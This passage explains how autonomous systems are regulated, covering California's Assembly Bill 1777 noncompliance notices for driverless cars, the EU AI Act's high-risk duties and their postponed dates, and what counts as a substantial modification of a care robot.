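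California police long had nobody to ticket when a driverless car broke a traffic law. Under Assembly Bill 1777, which took effect on 1 July 2026, an officer can send the manufacturer a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance". The manufacturer must forward it to the Department of Motor Vehicles, which can restrict or suspend the company's permit. The notice works more like an incident report than a speeding ticket. This suits a fleet because one software fault can affect every car, and a fine for each incident might cost less than the repair.

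The European Union's AI Act regulates how companies build and monitor AI systems. For high-risk systems, it requires risk management, suitable training data, technical documentation, automatic logs, human oversight, and adequate accuracy and robustness. The provider must assess whether the system conforms before selling it, sometimes with an outside body, and must monitor it afterwards. A system that follows the official European standards is presumed to meet the requirements those standards cover. This presumption does not cover traffic law or patients' rights, so a robot could meet the Act's requirements and still break a rule of care.

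An amendment has postponed the high-risk duties, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. Cars mostly remain under the EU's separate rules for vehicle approval. Calinescu and colleagues treat the Act as binding on ALMI, which is intended for use in the EU, but whether the robot is high-risk depends on its exact purpose and on how product law classifies it.

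A high-risk system needs a new assessment after a *substantial modification*, which is roughly a change that its provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects its compliance or purpose. Waymo's August release shows how hard such a change can be to recognise in advance. A similar update to a care robot might only improve its predictions of where people will walk, and its developers would have to notice that a rule about emergencies depends on those predictions.
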